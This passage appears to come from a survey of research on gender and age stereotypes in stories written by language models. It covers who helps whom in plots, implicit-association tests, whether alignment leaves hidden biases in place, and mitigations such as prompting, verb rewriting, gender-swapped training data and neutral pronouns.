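Researchers should therefore test either method on a sample before using it on a large collection. They should test each quality separately, because a word list or language model that works for communion may fail for ability. To tell a moderate match from no match, the sample should also contain more than 50 pairs, or longer stories.

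### Help and decisions in stories about age

Audits of plot usually cover fewer stories because a person or a program has to interpret each one. Sojib and colleagues collected 594 stories of about 500 words each from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B. The stories covered 22 everyday subjects, such as online banking, making friends and career growth. A third of the prompts asked for a story for "an older adult", a third for "a younger adult" and the rest for "a person".

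The study concerns age, but its questions would suit gender just as well: who the protagonist is if the prompt doesn't say, who helps, and who solves the main problem. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 answer these questions for every story, and they themselves read a selection of the stories about younger and older adults.

Stories generated from the prompt "a person" had a median protagonist age of 30, and only 6% of the protagonists were between 40 and 59. Human writers have defaults too. In the survey of stories about talking animals, people were more likely to make an animal male, whatever its species (University of Washington, 2026).

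The stories about older adults were mostly warm and often ended well, but they tended to begin with loss, as in one that compares a widower's home to a quiet museum. Technology typically helped older characters stay independent, whereas younger ones used it to try something new. A younger person helped the protagonist in 55% of the stories about older adults, while an older person helped in only 30% of those about younger adults.

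Older protagonists received help about as often as younger ones, but more of it came from their grandchildren's generation and less from their friends. Friends and others of the same age helped in only 8% of the stories about older adults, compared with roughly 30% of those about younger adults. Adding the two kinds of help gives about 60% for both groups, so the figures don't show that the models portray older people as needing more help.

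The type of help also differed. Younger protagonists tended to get advice and then make their own decisions, while some older protagonists had decisions made for them, as in the story where a daughter renovates her father's home for his safety. In another, an automated refrigerator locks a drawer "for your protection". The researchers found these scenes by reading and don't report how often they occurred, so it is unclear whether such stories are typical.

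Older protagonists solved the main problem in 46% of their stories and younger ones in 57% of theirs. This difference was not statistically significant, and it came almost entirely from Llama, where the figures were 33% for older protagonists and 64% for younger ones. With Gemini, both figures were 58%, and with GPT-5 they were 47% and 48%. None of the three models showed the mild tendency that the average suggests. Llama may have a substantial bias here, and the other two show no sign of one.

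All these percentages depend on Claude's coding, which no one checked against human coding. The researchers hid which model had written each story and which age the prompt had specified, but the stories usually made the age obvious. The instructions also said the study was about age and asked Claude to list age stereotypes such as dependence, which could have made it more likely to notice a grandson's help than a colleague's. But judging who fixed the problem is more concrete than judging which story has more warmth, so the poor agreement in *Once Upon a Bias* may not apply here. Having two people code even 100 of the stories would resolve much of this uncertainty.

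Comparing groups can also miss a plot that a model gives to every group. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked GPT-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The 11,800 stories contained national symbols and themes, but most had the same plot. The main character, who has always lived in a small town or has just come back to one, settles a modest local problem by reviving old customs and getting the neighbours together. Rettberg and Wigers consider this sameness itself a form of bias. They did not study gender, but a gender-swap test would miss a plot like this if a model gave it to both daughters and sons.

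### Whether short tests predict bias in stories

Because generating and analysing thousands of stories takes far more work than a short test, many developers rely on benchmarks in which a model completes a sentence or answers a multiple-choice question. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether results on these benchmarks predict what a model does in longer texts.

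Their short test gave nine models the beginning of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and measured how likely the next word was to be male ("he", "his") or female ("she", "her"). It covered 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men. For the longer texts, they asked the same models for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have one of these occupations, a short profile of an imaginary user of a product, and a simple paragraph for someone learning English. They scored all the results on how evenly a model divided occupations between men and women, whether it favoured one gender overall, and whether its choices followed occupational stereotypes.

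Results on the short test did not correlate significantly with results on the longer tasks. Choosing the least biased model on the short test was no better than chance at finding the least biased one for longer texts. Results on the longer tasks also had little relationship with one another, so a model that did well on bedtime stories might do badly on user profiles.

With only nine models, a correlation had to reach about 0.67 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. It also covered only gender and occupations, and Lum and colleagues acknowledge that short tests may work better for other kinds of bias. A developer has no good reason to treat a low score on a short test as evidence that a model's stories are fair, though the results don't show that short tests are useless.

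The bedtime-story task is limited because it measures only whether the child with a given occupation is a boy or a girl. A model that made half of its future surgeons girls would score perfectly, even if the girls in its stories succeeded because an uncle arranged everything and the boys succeeded on their own.

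## Why suppressing stated stereotypes leaves implied ones, and what reduces them

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text and becomes a *base model*. In the second, often called *alignment*, people or automated classifiers rate its answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. An answer claiming that women can't park gets a low rating, so the model learns not to give it. But a rater who reads the parking scene sees a man being helpful and has little reason to give it a low rating.

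This suggests the hypothesis that alignment removes only the stereotypes that raters notice. Bias that is visible only across many outputs would be especially likely to survive. Suppose men do the helping in 90% of a model's parking scenes. A rater who compares two answers to the same prompt can't see that percentage, so the rater could judge every scene sensibly and still leave the percentage unchanged. A stronger hypothesis is that alignment makes the hidden associations worse.

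### Models that pass direct tests

The best-known evidence comes from *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025 under another title. The researchers first gave GPT-4 existing bias tests, which it passed. When a question didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 answered 98% of the time that the information was insufficient.

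The researchers then turned the Implicit Association Test into a prompt, so "implicit bias" has its psychological sense here. The model receives two names or labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and a shuffled list of words. Half the words fit a stereotype of women and half a stereotype of men, and the model has to write one of the names after each word. The score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that fit the female stereotype) + (share of Ben's words that fit the male stereotype) − 1.

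In one typical answer, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. This answer scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A perfectly stereotyped answer would score 1, and random answers would average about 0. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found significant bias on 19 of 21 topics, although on one of them, sexual orientation, the models favoured the group that usually faces prejudice.

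In a second test, which is closer to storytelling, the model wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to assign the wedding workshop to Julia and the management workshop to Ben, although it overwhelmingly rejected statements such as "women are bad at managing people". The bias weakened when the model considered one person at a time. The stereotype lies in the comparison between the two people, as it does with the boy who rescues the boat while his sister waits.

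Both tests force a choice, so they show the direction of a model's bias but not how often it affects ordinary text. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4's word pairings predicted its decisions, but it did both tasks in a single prompt, so the pairings may have influenced the decisions. The researchers do not necessarily want a model without such associations, since it might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

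When the researchers asked GPT-4 to review its own answers, it mostly failed to notice the bias. A developer who used such a model to rate answers during training would therefore get little signal to correct them. The wording of the question may matter, though. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word pairings when asked in a follow-up whether it could be wrong.

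Other models also show bias on indirect tests but not on direct ones. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports no bias in seven models when researchers asked them directly. In the pairing task, however, most of the models matched negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.

### Whether alignment leaves the associations in place

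A model that passes direct tests but fails indirect ones is consistent with the hypothesis, but isolating the effect of alignment requires comparing the same model before and after it. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for race with Llama 3 70B. In the direct test, the model rated how far it agreed that "black" goes with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet". In the indirect test, it paired the words itself. Alignment reduced biased answers in the direct test from 49.6% to 8.1% but raised biased pairings in the indirect test from 64.1% to 91.4% (chance is 50%).

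These figures may support the stronger version of the hypothesis less than they seem to, because "black" and "white" are also colours. Sun and colleagues examined the internal numbers of a smaller Llama 3 model and found that the aligned version treated the words in the pairing task mainly as colours, whereas the base model gave the racial and colour meanings about equal weight. They argue that safety training had no effect because the aligned model didn't represent the topic as race. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, only 38.5% of the pairings were biased, which is below chance.

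The 91.4% could mostly reflect associations with colours, since English has long linked black with guilt and death. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly take it as racial, whatever the model was responding to. Either way, alignment worked on an indirect task when the group was obvious, which is evidence that it affects more than direct questions.

They reduced the bias by making the model more aware of race. After they trained the smaller model on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms, biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.4%. This remedy has no obvious equivalent for the parking scene. The words "the woman" already state her gender, so the model would have to recognise the claim about her instead.

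Other research suggests that safety-trained models respond strongly to particular words. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open-weight models (which anyone can download) refused more requests when the user claimed to be Black. The models hardly ever refused when only the user's dialect suggested that the user was Black.

Models are also more likely to refuse an association when it sounds insulting. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to fill in which group a description fitted. For caste, a hereditary ranking in South Asia, the models refused 8.7% of the negative descriptions but only 1.0% of the positive ones. For gender, the figures were 3.7% and 0.3%. This pattern would be expected if raters object to insults but let compliments pass. It resembles the descriptions in TriEval of female chief executives as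 empathetic and male ones as decisive.

Kumar and colleagues claim more broadly that aligned models resist stereotypes on obvious tests and reproduce them on less obvious ones, but some of their own figures suggest the opposite. When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose between two groups for a position or a resource, it refused 22.9% of the time, but every choice it made followed the stereotype. On sentence completion, a less obvious test, only 57% of its answers followed the stereotype.

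There is also evidence that alignment reduces bias in freer writing. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models clearly favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with further training did. Raters would notice open hostility, though, so this result is compatible with the weaker version of the hypothesis.

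Counting who helps whom in stories by the same model before and after alignment would settle the question for stories, but none of these studies did that. The weaker version of the hypothesis remains plausible, and the evidence for the stronger one comes mainly from two ambiguous words.

### Questions with indirect cues

Vedula and colleagues built the ImplicitBBQ benchmark to measure how much a model's answers change when a question only hints at someone's group. They began with existing questions that name the groups, such as one about an old man and a younger man. In the new version, Person A has wrinkles and Person B has smooth skin, and the model has to say which has trouble remembering things. The researchers drew 140 possible cues from ConceptNet, asked 110 people which group each one suggested, and kept the 60 on which people largely agreed.

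They tested 11 models on questions whose text contains the answer and on "ambiguous" questions whose text doesn't, so the right response is "unknown". For ambiguous questions, the bias score equals the share of stereotyped answers minus the share that go against the stereotype. If a model answers 100 of these questions with 27 "unknown", 52 stereotyped and 21 opposite answers, its score is 0.52 − 0.21 = 0.31.

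The eight open-weight models did about as badly as this example. With indirect cues, they correctly answered "unknown" to 27% of the ambiguous questions on average, and their mean bias score was 0.31. When the questions named the groups, the figures were 87% and 0.05. The bias from indirect cues nearly disappeared when the text contained the answer. When irrelevant details such as a blue pen replaced the cues, the models answered "unknown" at least 93% of the time, so the low rate with indirect cues was due to the content of those cues.

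Part of the effect may come from how people normally use language. When someone mentions a person's wrinkles just before asking who forgets things, the wrinkles seem to be offered as a clue, and a model could have learned that convention. The blue pen doesn't rule this out, because nobody would take a pen as a clue about memory.

The three commercial models had no such gap. The score rose from 0.02 to 0.10 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but fell from 0.06 to 0.03 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 0.12 to 0.09 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini guessed far more often with indirect cues, but its guesses went against the stereotype almost as often as they followed it. These models answered only a sample of 600 questions, so small differences mean little. Still, alignment doesn't seem to make a large gap unavoidable.

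Among the open-weight models, bias was worst for caste, with a mean score of 0.60, followed by social class (0.43), age (0.30), region (0.15) and religion (0.11). Gender was probably not the least affected category, although Vedula and colleagues describe it that way because several models scored near zero. Three of the eight models scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on gender, and if the overall score is a plain average of the six categories, the mean for gender must be roughly 0.25, higher than for region or religion.

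These questions don't name a person's group, while the parking scene implies a claim about women without stating it. The questions can also be answered "unknown", but a storyteller who needs someone to park the car has to choose a character. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* accordingly treats word associations, generated text and decisions as three separate places where bias can appear.

A high score on ImplicitBBQ or the word-pairing test is a reason to check a model's stories. It shows that the model has an association and uses it when a test forces a choice, but not how often women in the stories need help. A low score doesn't show that the stories are free of stereotypes either, because Lum and colleagues found no significant link between results on short tests and results in longer texts.

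### Instructions, examples and reasoning

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Vedula and colleagues tested three prompts. A safety prompt told the model to be fair and avoid stereotypes, a chain-of-thought prompt told it to reason step by step before answering, and a few-shot prompt combined the safety instructions with five worked examples. With indirect cues, either of the first two lowered the open-weight models' mean bias score from 0.31 to 0.13, a reduction of nearly 60%. The few-shot prompt lowered it to 0.06, a reduction of 79%.

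Vedula and colleagues say in their abstract that the first two methods fail to close the gap substantially, which is harsh given that these methods cut the bias by more than half. But the effects varied a lot. Safety instructions reduced the score by 90% for one model and 38% for another, and step-by-step reasoning slightly raised it for a third. With examples, the score for caste was still 0.23.

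The examples probably worked so well because they came from the same dataset and showed the model when to answer "unknown". With them, the models got 89% of the ambiguous questions right, compared with 56% for step-by-step reasoning. Learning to abstain helps with such questions, but it doesn't help a model decide who rescues the boat in a story. A developer would instead have to supply example stories with varied roles, which ImplicitBBQ did not test.

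*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (February 2026) seems more favorable to reasoning. It used the word-pairing test from Bai and colleagues, with 15 stereotypes and 50 runs for each. The researchers used a setting to turn reasoning on or off in Claude and Gemini, compared two OpenAI models, and prompted Llama to think step by step.

| Model | Bias score without reasoning | Bias score with reasoning |
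|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The average reduction was 39%, smaller than the 57% that Vedula and colleagues considered inadequate. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from how the two teams describe their results.

The results still conflict on step-by-step reasoning, which had no effect on Llama 3.3 70B in the word-pairing test but reduced its ImplicitBBQ score from 0.39 to 0.18. The most likely explanation is that the tests allow different answers. On ImplicitBBQ, reasoning can lead a model to answer "unknown" when the text doesn't settle the question. The word-pairing test requires a name for every word, so reasoning can reduce bias only if it concludes that the names should be mixed and the model then mixes them.

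The type of reasoning may also matter. Llama was only instructed to reason, whereas o3 and Claude have built-in reasoning, which could explain their larger reductions. But Gemini also has built-in reasoning, and it barely changed the score. The developers may have aligned their models differently, which outsiders can't check.

The researchers also tried the pairing test with neutral words such as "cause" and "restore", which tend to appear near bad and good things respectively. Reasoning did not weaken those associations. It seems to let a model apply what it has learned about social stereotypes without changing the underlying associations. This fits the hypothesis about alignment, and it suggests that the model must recognise a stereotype before reasoning can reduce the bias. One of the largest reductions was for the stereotype about women, men and careers, which is among the most familiar.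 A request for a story about a woman driving into town contains far fewer cues that stereotypes are relevant.

### Rewriting sentences to change a character's agency

A developer can also edit a story after the model has written it. In *PowerTransformer* (2020), Ma and colleagues describe a model that does this with connotation frames, the lexicon that records how much agency each verb gives the person acting. The sentence "Allie was failing science class" shows how it works:

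1. Software looks up the verbs in the lexicon. It finds that "failing" signals low agency and replaces it with a blank.
2. It adds a symbol for the desired level of agency, in this case high.
3. The model writes a new sentence based on the blanked one and the symbol.
4. At each word, the software adds a bonus to the score of every verb that the lexicon lists as high in agency. With a bonus of 5, the setting Ma and colleagues used, a listed verb's odds against an unlisted word rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

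The result is "Allie was taking science class."

Thousands of passive sentences paired with active versions would have made such a model easy to train, but no such collection existed, so Ma and colleagues used two substitute tasks. They trained the model to restore missing verbs in about 10,700 sentences from short stories and to paraphrase 45,000 lines of film and television subtitles. With paraphrasing alone, the model's output had the desired level of agency in 30% of cases. Adding the missing-verb task raised this to 77%, and adding the bonus raised it to 89%.

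A reader of the original sentence about Allie might conclude that she is bad at science, and nothing in the rewritten version suggests it. Ma and colleagues intended this kind of change in meaning, because a faithful paraphrase would preserve the bias. But the model edits one sentence at a time. If the next sentence says that Allie's brother offered to explain the homework again, the story still implies that she was struggling, and it makes less sense than before.

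The method can't repair the parking scene. In "The man guided the woman into the space", the verb gives agency to the man, so a verb with more agency would only make him more decisive. Repairing the scene would require changing who needs help, which the lexicon doesn't cover.

Ma and colleagues also rewrote sentences about female characters in 767 film scripts to give the women more agency. In the original scripts, high-agency verbs were associated with male characters (a regression coefficient of 1.2). The rewriting overcorrected, associating these verbs with female characters so strongly (−62.6) that the verbs alone would almost have revealed a character's gender. The researchers measured this with the same lexicon that had guided the rewriting, so the result shows that the program followed the lexicon, but not that viewers would find the women more capable. In a separate test on 100 story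 sentences, human raters preferred the program's versions to those of other programs for reaching the desired agency.

### Training on gender-swapped data

A developer can also change the training data instead of correcting each story. The basic method is to add a copy of each training text with the genders swapped. Suppose that a man helps a woman in 90 of 100 stories and a woman helps a man in the other 10. The copies contain 10 stories of the first kind and 90 of the second, so the combined set has 100 of each. Someone who read the whole set would no longer have reason to think that women are typically the ones who need help. Swapping therefore changes an implied claim that depends on how often each kind of story appears, even though each story keeps its plot and nearly all its words.

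Two recent methods use variations on this idea. In a 2026 method by Wei, Abdullah and Huang, described by Vedula and colleagues, models write balanced moral judgements about scenarios that differ only in gender, then train on those judgements. This reduced gender bias on several benchmarks and largely preserved the models' other abilities. Finkley and colleagues mention another method that changes "women in the kitchen" to "men in the kitchen". But balanced moral judgements don't necessarily lead to balanced roles in stories, and benchmark scores can't show whether they do.

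Swapping gendered words in training text has limits. Like the gender-swap test, it leaves the age stereotype in "despite her age" untouched. It also produces sentences about pregnant men unless someone makes exceptions, and software has to work out whether each "her" should become "him" or "his". A developer who adds swapped texts only late in training has to counteract what the model learned earlier from a much larger amount of unbalanced text. Even after swapping, readers may interpret a man's tears differently from a woman's.

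### Avoiding gender altogether

A model can also avoid gender stereotypes by not giving a character a gender. But the characters that do get a gender can still be mostly male. In the 23,800 animal stories that Finkley and colleagues collected, 40.6% of the animals were male and only 2.2% were female. The table gives the figures for each model and for people, and its last column shows the percentage of female animals among those with a gender.

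| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% | 25% |

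If the models had started from the human pattern and made some animals neutral at random, about a quarter of the animals that still had a gender would be female. The actual share was 5%, or 8% in the stories set at a river, which are the fairest comparison because survey participants received only that setting. Female bears appeared in 8 of 3,400 stories. A child who heard many of these stories would meet many male heroes and many animals called "it", but almost no female ones. Finkley and colleagues conclude that making characters neutral can erase female ones.

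It is less certain whether neutrality caused the omission. The researchers speculate that developers encouraged neutral language to counter known biases, but they did not test the same models before alignment. The table doesn't suggest that less neutrality would bring female characters back. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model and came closest to the human balance among gendered animals, while GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and made nearly all of its gendered animals male. Mistral was also highly neutral but had almost no female animals.

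There is a good case for neutral language here. The prompt doesn't give the animal a gender, and a model that writes "it" doesn't add one. Children can imagine the mouse as a girl, a boy or neither. A story in which a mouse without a gender mends the boat doesn't suggest that boats are for boys. Finkley and colleagues support inclusive language in general but doubt that these stories are an example of it. The models almost never used "they" for an animal, and "it" can make a talking character seem less like a person.

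They would prefer models to distribute genders more evenly. The software could simply choose a gender at random before the story begins, perhaps with "neutral" as an option. Female animals would then appear as often as male ones, but the model would still decide what happens to the animals at the river, including which of them needs rescuing.
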